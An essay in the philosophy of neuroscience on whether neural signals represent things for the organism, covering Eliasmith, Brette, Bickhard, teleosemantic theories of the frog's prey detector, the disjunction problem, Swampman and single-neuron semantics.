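Eliasmith concedes that, strictly speaking, we can't adopt an animal's perspective, because we are not the animal. His method is still a third-person description, but one "filtered" through the animal. The scientist makes inferences only from the information that reaches the animal, and uses outside knowledge to check them.

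In the H1 study, however, the experimenters needed outside knowledge to calculate the joint probability, and therefore p(s | r), as well as to check the answers. To use p(s | r), the fly would need its own model of how stimuli and responses go together. Eliasmith suggests that animals are born with a rough model and improve it through experience, citing evidence that three-month-old infants perceive objects as unified wholes. This evidence makes innate expectations plausible, but it doesn't show that infants, let alone flies, have anything like p(s | r).

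Eliasmith also bases a theory of content on the joint probability. According to his statistical dependence hypothesis, a neuron's responses get their content from the set of causes they depend on most strongly across all stimulus conditions. A particular response refers to the cause it depends on most strongly under the conditions at the time. Because these two can differ, the theory allows for misrepresentation. When the lights in a row flash in quick succession, as on a theatre marquee, H1 responds as it would to motion. Its responses depend most strongly on velocity across all conditions, so this response means that something is moving at a certain velocity. But it refers to the flashes, and nothing is moving, so the content is false.

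This result depends on how one groups the causes. H1's responses depend on "motion or rapid flashes" at least as strongly as on motion alone, because the broader category also predicts the firing during the flashes. If that category counts as a single set of causes, H1's response to the flashes was not an error. Eliasmith acknowledges that he must justify treating velocities and nearby flashes as distinct, and leaves that justification to earlier work.

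In that earlier work, *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) asks how a neural state can be about a dog when a cat caused it. He also asks where to draw the line in the chain of causes, since photons hitting the retina and the dog's ancestors also cause a "dog" state. As with the midbrain neuron and the auditory nerve, H1's activity tends to depend most strongly on a cause inside the animal, in this case the activity of the photoreceptors. The hypothesis therefore needs another rule to exclude such causes. Even with that rule, only someone who can see that the lights are standing still can tell that H1 is wrong.

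### Can a correspondence inform the organism?

Brette and Bickhard think that an account of representation for the organism can't rely on such a person. Their argument has four premises:

1. A correspondence between a signal and something else informs only those who already know what the signal corresponds to.
2. An organism cannot observe the outer end of the correspondence between its neural activity and the world, because whatever it learns about the world reaches it as more neural activity.
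3. A representation must have content for the organism that has it.
4. The organism must be able, at least in principle, to detect that the content is false.

If these claims are true, a correlation between spikes and stimuli, however strong, is not enough to make the spikes a representation for the organism.

The first premise is Brette's point that neural codes carry information only by reference. A pilot who sees a needle pointing to 40 on an unlabelled dial learns nothing from it without knowing whether the dial shows fuel or temperature. In *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor*, Mirski and Bickhard (2019) call the problematic view behind the coding metaphor "encodingism". In a passage that Brette quotes, they argue that an encoding requires an interpreter who already knows both ends of the relation and the relation itself. A theory of the mind is supposed to explain that knowledge.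 If a reader inside the brain has it, we have to explain how that reader represents the world, which would take another reader, and so on without end.

One reply is that evolution or learning can build the mapping into the brain. A frog doesn't need to compare its cells with flies if frogs with the right connections between eye and tongue left more offspring over many generations. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, follow Bickhard in rejecting this reply. They argue that this history lies outside the frog and has no causal role in it now, and that only an external observer can know about it. But the connections this history produced are inside the frog and do move its tongue. So the objection shows that the frog doesn't know what its cells indicate, but not that they indicate nothing, unless content has to be something the organism knows.

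A second reply is that a system can use a signal without knowing what it refers to. The stretch reflex works even though nothing in the spinal cord knows about muscle length. This stops the regress, because the receiver only has to respond to the signal, not interpret it. Brette, however, argues that the neurons and muscle in this reflex form a feedback loop with a stable state, and that we can explain it without looking for a code of stretch or a subtraction. If he is right, successful use shows only that the signal has useful effects, and we need a further reason to call it a representation.

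Other commentators defended less demanding views. Barack and Jaegle argued that Brette mischaracterises the causal claims in coding analyses, which they consider coherent and essential for building models of the brain. That may be true of scientists' explanations from outside the animal, but Brette's argument is about what the signals mean to the animal. Birch and Smortchkova (2019) agreed with Brette that loose talk of coding conflates representing a property with merely detecting it. They want to replace such talk with explicit, strict conditions for neural representation, and note that philosophers have already proposed several such theories. One can therefore accept much of Brette's criticism without accepting that the organism has to know what its signals correspond to.

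### The paradox of the efficient code

If the mapping isn't built in, the brain might learn it from the signals, but Brette argues on his blog that this becomes harder as the code becomes more efficient. An efficient code removes every regularity that would make the signal longer than necessary, but a receiver that doesn't know the mapping needs those regularities to interpret the signal.

Suppose a source sends four messages with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The most efficient code assigns them 0, 10, 110 and 111, and uses 1.75 binary digits per message on average. In the resulting stream, zeros and ones are equally common and follow each other at random, like tosses of a fair coin, so an eavesdropper would find no pattern. If the code had used two digits for every message, the eavesdropper could at least have noticed that some pairs are more common than others.

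Brette concludes that the more efficient a code is, the less its receiver can interpret it. And if each neuron has its own code, adapted to its own inputs, neurons can't interpret one another's signals.

The paradox holds for a receiver that has only a perfectly compressed signal. But real neurons are not perfectly efficient, and their responses often overlap, so a receiver with inputs from many cells can still find regularities. The receiver may also have suitable connections from birth. Most importantly, an animal can move and observe how its signals change, which an eavesdropper can't do.

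### The rewired vessel and the iguana

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë used a thought experiment to show how much movement can reveal. Engineers are steering an underwater vessel by remote control when a sea monster mixes up the cables to its cameras, sonar and mechanical arms. The lights and dials on the control panel no longer make sense, and the engineers can't look outside. But by systematically pressing buttons and seeing which lights change, they can work out which buttons move the vessel and which lights belong to which sensors.

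The engineers have an advantage over a newborn animal because they already know that the vessel exists and has cameras and arms. Brette wants to explain how an organism without that advantage could build up knowledge from relations between its sensory signals and its actions. His example is an iguana that learns how the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and the other changes as it turns its head.

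Suppose the delay is 100 microseconds multiplied by the sine of the angle between the iguana's nose and the source of the sound. If the source is 30 degrees to the left, the delay is 50 microseconds. It falls to 34 after the iguana turns 10 degrees towards the source, to 17 after 20 degrees, and to zero after 30. To learn this relation, the iguana only has to learn how each movement changes the signals from its ears, without knowing about angles or microseconds. It can then use the delay to predict how far it would have to turn to make the delay disappear. It can also find out that the prediction was wrong if the delay stays the same however far it turns, which means the source must be moving with its head.

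Brette calls the study of such laws "subjective physics" because the organism, like a physicist, has to discover the laws of the world through observation and experiment. Schultz and Gava objected that information can't be built, presumably because processing can only reduce Shannon information. Brette replied that by "information" he meant knowledge that the organism acquires. He also argues that neural codes are too unstructured to represent relations. A firing rate of 40 spikes per second can correspond to a delay, but it can't represent how the delay would change if the head turned. A defender of codes could answer that the connections between cells might contain that rule, but then the connections would represent it rather than the firing rate.

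An iguana can learn how to face a sound from the relation between its signals and movements, but it can't learn from this relation whether a signal means "left" or "right". Imagine a second iguana whose ears and neck muscles are both connected in mirror image. A sound on its left produces the signal that a sound on the right produces in the first iguana. It responds with the command that would turn the first iguana to the right. In its own body, this command causes a turn to the left, so it finds the sound just as well. Both animals learn the same rule, although an observer would say that the same signal means "left" in one and "right" in the other.

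Brette might accept that result, since "left" and "right" are the observer's labels. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word "Umwelt" for the world as it is meaningful to a particular animal, in contrast to the surroundings an outsider would describe. The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin calls confusing the experimenter's perspective with the animal's a "clash of Umwelts". Brette gives an example from a children's book in which animals find a potty, and the frog thinks it is a bathtub, the dog a bowl and the mouse a slide. Real animals also perceive the same surroundings differently. For example, some species have colour vision with more dimensions than others.

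But turning the head until the delay disappears can't fully explain how animals locate sounds. A cat can direct its eyes to the source of a click lasting only 100 microseconds, which ends long before the cat has moved. Brette cites this against theories that explain behaviour by feedback alone. He accepts that some notion of representation is needed, because the cat acts on the position of the source after the signals have stopped. In Bickhard's theory, representations are anticipations of possible interactions and of how these would affect the organism's further activity. Brette finds this promising, but admits that it raises more questions than it answers.

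### Errors that the system can detect

Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake expects it to move and perhaps to bite. If it lies still when they poke it, they can discover the mistake themselves. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use this example to explain Bickhard's requirement, under which a state indicates snakes for a system to the extent that the system can detect when it has applied the state wrongly.

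They apply the same test to artificial networks. A network that processes its input in a single pass might classify a young face with painted wrinkles as old. An observer who knows the person's age will call this an error, but if the network has only learned to detect wrinkles, it has detected them correctly. Bayesian inference doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an agent can only look at a red ball (ball A) or a green ball and infer which one it is seeing. It can calculate p(s | r), but "ball A" is then just another name for red, and the agent cannot be mistaken about it. On this view, Eliasmith's method can accurately estimate the stimulus without producing a representation.

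Because the requirement is only that errors be detectable in principle, a mouse that is killed after mistaking a snake for a rope is not a counterexample. It could have discovered the mistake by looking again. It is harder to explain why a creature that could never correct an error can't make one. A person may have no way to check a false belief about the distant past, but the belief is still false. A creature can also have beliefs without being able to think about whether they are true.

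An organism can only compare some of its signals with others. When the supposed snake lies still, the person can tell that the expectation and the later signals conflict, but not which of them is wrong. The animal might be a real snake keeping still, and the person would then be giving up a true belief. So detectable error lets the organism revise its states for its own reasons, but whether a revision is correct still depends on the world.

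### Representations as falsifiable memory patterns

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose a specific way for a system to detect its errors. They start from the idea that a representation must be able to occur without the thing it represents. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the second is a sign that the first has fallen, and it topples the third. But the second domino's fall is enough to explain the third's, so saying that it represents the first adds nothing to the explanation. A brain, by contrast, has to infer that a snake is present from incomplete evidence, and the inferred snake has properties that it isn't currently showing.

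Their main example is salt. Salt looks white, tastes salty, makes people thirsty when they eat too much of it, and helps to preserve meat. Each of these facts becomes a pattern in memory, such as {tasting, salty} or {looking, white}. If the substance is salt, the elements of a pattern should be either mostly present or mostly absent. A pattern applies once enough of its elements are present, which in the simple example means half. The system infers salt if at least one pattern is complete, no pattern that applies is incomplete, and nothing unexpected happens:

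| What the system senses | {looking, white} | {tasting, salty} | Is it salt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking, white | Complete | Doesn't apply | Yes |
| Looking, white, tasting, salty | Complete | Complete | Yes |
| Looking, white, tasting | Complete | Incomplete | No |
| Looking, white, mould | Complete | Doesn't apply | No, because salt doesn't grow mould |

In the first row, the system infers from a substance's colour alone that it is salt, and expects it to taste salty. In the third row, the system has tasted the substance and can reject its own inference. Any event that its known patterns don't explain counts as evidence against salt, so it doesn't need a list of everything that salt never does.

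Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya simulated a small network to show that neurons could carry out this test. The network has one unit for salt and one for sugar. The two units inhibit each other, so they compete to explain the input, and each excites itself, so it can stay active when the input stops. Every sensory element, such as "salty", has two error units. One becomes active if the element is missing when it should be present, and the other if it is present when it should be absent. When "salt", "tasting" and "salty" are all active, excitation and inhibition cancel out and the error units stay inactive. If "tasting" is active without "salty", the error unit that detects a missing "salty" becomes active. The summed activity of all the error units then inhibits the salt and sugar units.

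The simulation shows that a simple circuit can represent something in its absence and withdraw a hypothesis that later signals contradict, with no observer to correct it. It doesn't show how a brain would learn the patterns. The network always treats a mismatch as evidence against the hypothesis, even if a faulty sensor caused it. A white powder that tasted salty would pass both tests whatever its chemistry, so the unit its designers call "salt" can at most represent a white, salty substance.

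The proposal also implies a test for real brains. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya argue that a tuning curve isn't enough to establish a representation, and that experiments should also test whether the activity occurs when the stimulus is absent, for example when the animal plans or imagines something, and whether it can elicit error signals when the animal's expectations fail. Neither H1's S-shaped curve nor its straight line shows whether H1's activity meets these two conditions.

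## How function and use fix content and make error possible

A fire alarm can be false because people gave it the purpose of signalling fire. Teleosemantic theories hold that biological or learned function plays the same role in an animal. If one of these theories is right, an animal's internal states can have content for the animal, and can misrepresent, even if the animal cannot inspect its own neural code. Philosophers have tested most versions on the same example, a frog that snaps at small dark moving things.

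### The frog and the toad

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will starve among food that doesn't move, but leaps at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single optic nerve fibres in frogs that lay still, and used magnets to move objects across the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the eye. Earlier experimenters had studied these fibres with small spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues also wanted to show the frogs things they might eat or flee from. They found four main groups of fibres. One group responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges, one to dimming, and one to small dark objects with a curved outline.

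The fibres that respond to small dark objects are selective. When Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, such a fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The lighting made little difference. They named these fibres "convexity detectors", after the feature that excited the fibres most, but said they were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". Much of the later philosophical dispute is about which name is right.

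Because the frogs weren't hunting, the recordings showed what excites the fibres but not what their firing does. *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes later work that fills much of this gap. Ewert and his coworkers moved black shapes around a toad and counted how often it turned towards them. A stripe attracted the toad when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, but not when it stood at right angles to its direction of movement. One type of neuron in the optic tectum, a midbrain area that receives signals from the eye, also responded more to the worm-like stripe, although cells in the retina did not. In freely moving toads, such a neuron's firing rose sharply just before the toad turned towards the worm-like stripe. When the stripe was upright, the neuron fired only one or two spikes and the toad stayed still. Electrically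 stimulating the layer that contains these neurons made toads try to catch prey that wasn't there. Land-living frogs and toads in general share the preference for worm-like stripes, which is strongest in the common toad and weakest in water frogs.

A piece of cardboard can make a healthy animal hunt. Toads snap at dummies so reliably that researchers have used this behavior to find the faintest light in which toads can see, according to *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination*. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain that similar experiments on frogs naturally suggest that prey-catching relies only on features the cardboard shares with real prey. This inference fails if the frogs process such unnatural objects by some other mechanism. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about the content of the frog's signal, decades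 after discovering what it does.

### The disjunction problem

Suppose a cell in a frog's brain fires whenever a fly or a small dark pellet moves past, and the frog snaps at both. The pellet seems to have fooled the frog, but why isn't the pellet simply one of the things the cell represents?

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both make the cell fire, so its content is "fly or pellet", which is true in both cases. If a drifting seed also makes it fire, the content becomes "fly, pellet or seed". Any cause that might have counted as an error is added to the content, so the cell can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Statistics can't solve it, because the firing depends on pellets as well as flies.

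An obvious repair is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, but someone has to decide which conditions are normal. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) uses tree rings to explain an early version of this idea, which the philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977. The number of rings gives the tree's age if the climate was normal, but a tree that lived through severe droughts and fires may have fewer rings than years. Martínez argues that if scientists decide which conditions are normal for a brain area, the result is only a theory of what its activity represents for scientists.

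Functions may pick out the right conditions without anyone having to decide what they are. Hearts pump blood and also make noises that are useful to doctors, but only a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. On the usual account, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to preserve them. An organ can therefore have a function that it doesn't perform. For example, a pineal gland that is too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004, co-written by Karen Neander and now covering work up to 2022). Many theorists hold that learning can also create functions, when an animal keeps a response because it brought a reward. Training an artificial network may create them too.

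Eating pellets never kept a frog alive, so pellets don't help explain why frogs have this cell. All teleosemantic theories use this fact to distinguish flies from pellets. But they differ on whose function matters, and one of them implies that responding to a pellet isn't a mistake.

### What the signal indicates

Fred Dretske started from indication. A state indicates a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports his doorbell example. In a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels start ringing them, a ring no longer indicates a visitor. Indication can't be false, because if nobody is there, the ring didn't indicate a visitor. Dretske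 therefore distinguished what a state indicates from what it has the function of indicating. Roughly, a state represents a condition if evolution or learning recruited it to cause a movement because it indicated that condition. In the frog, evolution would have connected the cell to the tongue because its firing indicated food. When a pellet makes the cell fire, the cell fails to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

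This requires perfect reliability during recruitment. Ancestral frogs surely snapped at drifting seeds sometimes, so the firing never indicated food in Dretske's strict sense, and evolution couldn't have recruited it for doing so. Martínez uses a weaker notion, which requires only that the firing make food more probable. The cell in the earlier example meets this condition because its firing raises the probability of an edible insect from 1% to 15%. But its firing also makes a drifting leaf more probable, so the function has to play a larger part in determining the content.

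Dretske worried more about another difficulty, which he illustrated with ocean bacteria that oxygen harms. They contain tiny magnets that align with the earth's magnetic field and so guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This is misrepresentation only if the magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked correctly. Evolutionary history doesn't determine which function they have, because the magnets indicate low oxygen by indicating the field. The frog's cell likewise indicates food by indicating a pattern of light on the retina.

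Dretske's solution was to limit determinate content to animals that can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. If an animal could come to recognise food by its smell, its sound or the colour of its container, no fixed list of nearer causes would match everything the state responds to. But the philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that an animal stops learning when it dies, and the list is then complete. The solution also fits toads badly. Ewert reports in *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* (1987) that toads distinguish prey from non-prey after metamorphosis without any experience of catching it, although experience can partly modify this ability. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general condition for content, which left him without an answer for innate detectors.

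### What the receiver needs

Ruth Millikan put more weight on the receiver. In the frog, the visual system produces a signal and the mechanism that controls snapping receives it. Her method for finding the signal's content has three steps:

1. Find the function of the receiver. Ancestral snapping mechanisms helped frogs to survive by feeding them, so the function is to provide food.
2. Look at the past occasions on which the receiver performed this function, and so contributed to its own preservation.
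3. Ask what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions for the snap to succeed in its usual way. The answer is food, at the place and time of the signal.

The content is therefore "there is frog food here now", and a pellet makes it false. The signal doesn't have to be reliable. In the earlier example, edible insects didn't cause most of a cell's spikes. On Millikan's theory the spikes would still mean food, because only the insects fed the frog. Similarly, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. By the same reasoning, the slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving helps only when there is danger. The theory also gives a reason to think the frog's signal represents the food rather than the light it reflects, because light doesn't feed the frog.

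Several objections claim that this method yields the wrong contents. A snap feeds the frog only if there is gravity and enough oxygen, but the signal surely doesn't mean "food, gravity and oxygen". Defenders can answer that only conditions specific to the signal count, and oxygen is present whether or not the cell fires. Infected flies are harder to exclude. They might kill a frog instead of nourishing it, so the content might have to be "food that is not infected, with no crow standing nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if it had access to signs of infection. She may be right, but then the producer's function also limits the content, and the receiver's needs alone don't fix it.

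The philosopher Paul Pietroski makes the point with an invented species, the kimu. A mutation gives these colour-blind creatures an enjoyable inner state that red things cause. Every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection preserved the mutation only because it kept the kimu away from the snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state means something like "no snorf here". But the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted among the snorf, and they may not even recognise a snorf in front of them. Pietroski concludes that they represent red. Millikan accepts the unintuitive content and answers that a state needn't represent what causes it. She argues that a tortoise can recognise something as food even though nutritional value can't affect its eyes.

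### What the detector responds to

Neander drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that frogs can't see nutritional value. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to, and a system responds to something only if it causes a change in the system. Nutritional value never caused anything in a frog's visual system, so selection can't have favoured the system for responding to it. Selection favoured a response to small, dark, moving things because they were nutritious often enough. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sums up the contrast as "This is food" versus "This is a small dark moving thing".

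Light patterns on the retina also cause the response, so Neander added a condition to exclude them from the content. Selection favoured responding to the light because that was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. The content therefore includes the object but not the light.

Neander based her case on the science of toads rather than on intuitions about invented examples. According to *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her 2017 book, she held that a perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and that the brain must be able to extract visual content from the retina by further processing. These principles fit Ewert's explanation of prey-catching, which relates an object's extent along its direction of movement to its extent across it. They also suggest a more exact content for the toad's perceptual state than "small,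 dark and moving", such as "something is moving here that is narrow across its direction of movement".

On this theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly. Its visual system has done its job, but the frog is unlucky, because most small dark moving things in its natural surroundings are edible and the pellet isn't. Neander could still allow for error, as when a frog with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Similarly, when Ewert destroyed an area that inhibits a toad's prey-selective neurons, the neurons and the toad both stopped distinguishing the worm-like stripe from the upright one. On Neander's theory, a neuron that fires strongly for an upright stripe after this damage misrepresents the stripe.

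The causal requirement limits what the theory can explain. Thoughts about tomorrow, for example, need a different explanation, because future days don't cause them. Neander offered the theory only for sensory and perceptual states, but Todd Ganson argues that it has trouble even with these, because vision estimates distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it.

### Food, flies or small dark things

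Several philosophers also defend "fly", or more generally the natural kind whose members tend to be small, dark, moving and nutritious all at once. The proposals differ over which snaps are mistakes:

| What the frog snaps at | "Food is here" | "A fly is here" | "Something small, dark and moving is here" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fly | True | True | True |
| An edible beetle | True | False | True |
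| A moving pellet | False | False | True |
| A hand, after brain damage | False | False | False |

Jerry Fodor took this disagreement as a reason to reject teleosemantics. Suppose that in the frog's natural surroundings all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Then any frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small dark moving things, and both habits benefit it equally. Natural selection can't favour one over the other, so Fodor concluded that function doesn't determine content.

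Even if the properties do not always occur together, selection favours a chain of effects at once. Neander's example is a population of antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin spread. It increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them live on higher ground, where richer pasture kept them healthier. All of these effects helped the new form spread, and any of them could count as its function. The frog's detector likewise responded to small dark things, helped the frog catch them, and so fed it.

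Millikan and Neander can both answer Fodor, because each adds a rule that selects one link in the chain. Millikan selects the condition that the receiver needs, and Neander selects the one that causes the producer's response. They agree about the frog's wiring and its evolution, so no recording from the tectum would show which of them is right. They disagree about what content should explain. "Food" explains why snapping usually benefits the frog, and "small, dark and moving" explains how the frog picks out its targets and why a pellet triggers snapping as well as a fly does.

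Some philosophers accept the indeterminacy. Daniel Dennett considers it harmless in such simple cases. Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness and sees good reasons to think that it doesn't spread to human beliefs. Accepting it seems most reasonable for the frog, whose signal mainly serves one kind of action. The contents in dispute all rule out "a looming predator", and they all make the signal false when a frog with brain damage snaps at a hand. But if the signal has no single content, the pellet is not a clear example of misrepresentation, although philosophers have often used it as one.

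### Tasks that a system performs

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, builds on Millikan's approach but doesn't require a brain to divide neatly into producers and receivers. He begins with what he calls task functions. A system has a task function if it produces an outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and if some process has stabilised that outcome. The process can be natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the survival of the individual organism. A plant that closes its flowers in response to changes in both temperature and light just meets the condition for robustness, while one that responds only to temperature doesn't.

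The system must also produce the outcome through internal states that stand in a useful relation to the world. The relation can be a correlation, as between a spike and an insect, or a structural correspondence, as between a map and a landscape. On Shea's view, these states must also interact in internal processes that help to perform the task. In a reply to critics, he argues that these features occur together because natural selection and learning favour robust outcomes, and computing with states that carry information about the world is a good way to achieve them.

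The frog's feeding seems to qualify under Shea's account, since the frog catches prey in different places and the responses of the fibres that Lettvin and colleagues studied hardly depend on the lighting. The fibres' firing correlates with both food and small dark moving things. Shea fixes the content by looking for the correlation that directly explains how the system performs its task. The presence of small dark things explains why the frog gets fed only if we add that such things are usually food. The presence of food explains it without this extra step, so the account seems to favour "food" as the content. It may therefore have the same problem with infected flies as Millikan's account. Critics such as Michael Rescorla also think that Shea's requirements are too weak, so that too many systems count as having representations.

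### Maps and place cells

A map represents a town through the relations between its points, so no single point needs to resemble the place it stands for. Let f pair each point on the map with a place in the town. The map has the right structure if, for any points a, b and c, a is nearer to b than to c exactly when f(a) is nearer to f(b) than to f(c). A visitor can then use the map to find which of two places is nearer, instead of walking to both.

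Correspondences of this kind are easy to find. Books ordered by height correspond to an equal number of towns ordered by population, but the books don't represent the towns. For structural representation, a system must also use the relations between its internal states, and use them because they match relations in the world.

Shea's main case is the hippocampus of the rat. The firing of a place cell correlates with the animal's location. Cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate one another, and the animal can use these links to work out a route. A chain of cells can become active while the animal is somewhere else. Baker and colleagues cite research that interprets such activity as imagined routes through a maze, including routes the mouse had never taken. The animal's current location doesn't cause this activity the way a fly makes the frog's cell fire, so theories that identify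 content with a present cause have trouble explaining what it represents.

A map can be partly wrong, whereas the frog's signal is either true or false of the thing in front of it. Suppose a rat at A can reach food at D through B, or by a longer route through C and E. The links between its place cells match all the corridors. Overnight, an experimenter blocks the corridor from B to D. In the morning, the cells for A, B and D become active in turn, and the rat runs into the new wall. Its map is now wrong about the link between B and D but still correct about the other corridors.

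The rat's map still matches the maze as it was the day before, and any wrong map is an accurate map of some possible place. The rat's map can be wrong only if it is about this maze as it is today. The earlier version of the encyclopedia entry makes the same point with the example of someone who sees a crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The content of their perceptual state is "cat", and its target, in Robert Cummins's term, is the paper. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between content and target. The rat's map has today's maze as its target because the rat is using it to choose a path through that maze.

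### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles in a swamp creates an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman talks and acts like Davidson, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the usual account none of his organs has a function and none of his brain states has content. Similarly, a swamp frog's cell would represent nothing, even though the frog would snap at flies as skilfully as any other, and many people find these conclusions absurd.

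One way to avoid the result is to define functions without reference to history. Bence Nanay proposes, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Since catching flies would help the swamp frog survive, its cell could have content from the start. Critics have attacked this definition, and most teleosemanticists keep the historical one.

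Millikan and Neander answered instead that the intuition about Swampman is mistaken. In 1700, people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but there could never have been any, because water is H₂O. If content is by nature a product of selection, a Swampman with thoughts is likewise imaginable but impossible. Biologists already classify some things by their history. An animal that arose by chance would not be anyone's offspring, whatever it looked like. David Papineau claims only that content in the actual world consists in selection, so a merely possible Swampman with thoughts would not refute him. Peter Schulte objects that such a theory no longer explains what content is, since content could then exist without selection.

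The comparison with water is a fair reply to an argument from intuition, but it assumes a historical theory is correct and gives no reason to accept one. It is also less convincing for conscious experience. If Swampman has the same sensations as Davidson, it will seem to him that something is red, and that seems to be a state with content. Teleosemanticists must deny either that he has the sensations or that having them requires content.

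Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no task functions when Swampman first appears. But learning and an organism's own survival can stabilise behaviour, so Swampman starts to acquire task functions as he goes on living. A swamp frog that survives on flies would soon have a history of success that explains why it is still alive to catch more. This makes the result much less strange, although the frog's first snap at a fly still has no content.

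### Can history explain what a frog does now?

Swampman is also the strongest support for an objection that Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya take from Mark Bickhard. If a frog and its swamp copy move their tongues in exactly the same way, the frog's evolutionary history makes no difference to the movement, because the spikes and the present wiring fully explain it. Content that depends on history therefore seems as superfluous as the claim that the second domino in a row represents the first.

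Defenders can concede that a frog's history doesn't itself move its tongue. A vending machine also treats a genuine coin and a perfect forgery alike, because where a coin was made has no effect on the mechanism. But spikes and muscles don't explain why frogs have a cell with these connections at all. Frogs have it because the connections helped earlier frogs catch food. That explanation is false of the swamp frog, whose wiring is an accident.

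Shea instead uses content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. A frog may snap twice with identical spikes and movements, yet swallow a fly the first time and a pellet the second. Nothing inside the frog up to the snap explains the difference. We can explain it by saying that food was present only the first time, or that the signal was true the first time and false the second. A sceptic could plausibly say that, for a single snap, the presence of food is the whole explanation and calling the signal true adds nothing. Calling signals true or false explains more when a brain combines many of them, as when a rat with a blocked corridor takes a wrong turn because one link in its map is false and the rest are correct.

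Hearts had the function of pumping blood long before anyone discovered it. Similarly, teleosemantic theories don't require the frog to know its history for its states to have content. Nor do they require, as Bickhard does, that the frog be able to find out that a pellet wasn't food. Someone who thinks that content must be available to the animal itself will find this unsatisfying, and teleosemantics has no argument that should change their mind.

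Teleosemanticists say that a signal has content "for the organism" when it has that content because of its role in the organism's success. The organism doesn't have to know that the signal has content. Nothing in a tree responds to the number of its rings, so the rings represent the tree's age only to people who count them. In a frog, the snapping mechanism acts on the cell's signal, and frogs have both because together they helped the frogs' ancestors catch food.

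## What signals can mean to a single neuron

The neurons that make a frog snap at a fly never touch the fly. A neuron gets most of its input as transmitter, a chemical that other cells release at junctions called synapses. Even if a signal in the frog's brain means "food" to the frog, it may not mean "food", or anything else about the frog's surroundings, to the neuron that receives it.

### What reaches the cell

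Transmitter arriving at a synapse slightly changes the voltage across the receiving cell's membrane, and the change soon fades. The cell fires when enough of these changes add up. Suppose each incoming spike raises the voltage by 5 millivolts, the cell fires at 15 millivolts above its resting level, and each change decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so that 37% of it is left after that time. Three spikes that arrive together make the cell fire. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the voltage when the third one arrives is only

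5e^(−20/20) + 5e^(−10/20) + 5 ≈ 1.84 + 3.03 + 5 ≈ 9.9 millivolts

and the cell stays silent. Nothing in this calculation depends on what caused the spikes. A fly, a pellet and an experimenter's electrode would all have the same effect on the cell if they caused the same spikes at the same times.

In *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, Brette asks whether a neuron could ever find the statement "10 Hz means horizontal bar" to be false. The cell cannot check the statement if "horizontal" refers to something outside it, and the statement is true by definition if "horizontal" refers to whatever makes the cell fire ten times per second. An organism, by contrast, can relate the firing of its temperature-sensitive neurons to sweating and other events that it senses in different ways. Brette allows one exception, which is that a neuron's present state could carry information for the neuron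 about its own future state.

Eliasmith nevertheless attributes perspectives to single neurons and brain areas as well as to whole brains. This doesn't require knowing what the information that reaches a cell is about, because one can describe that information as a flow of energy. The cell in the example has a perspective because three spikes affect it differently when they arrive together than when they arrive apart. This doesn't establish that the difference is about anything. In 2012 the philosopher Rosa Cao argued that single neurons have little or no access to semantic information about the world outside the organism.

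### Competence and flexibility

Cao's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A signal has semantic content only for a competent receiver, one that can gain rewards from its environment by acting on the signal.
2. The receiver must also have some flexibility in how it responds.
3. Single neurons meet these conditions weakly at best.
4. So signals between single neurons are only weakly semantic at best, and representing the world requires a receiver at the level of the organism.

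The first premise comes from teleosemantics. If nothing can go well or badly for a receiver, it is hard to see what would make a signal to it false. The second premise excludes receivers that can respond in only one way, such as the third domino in a row.

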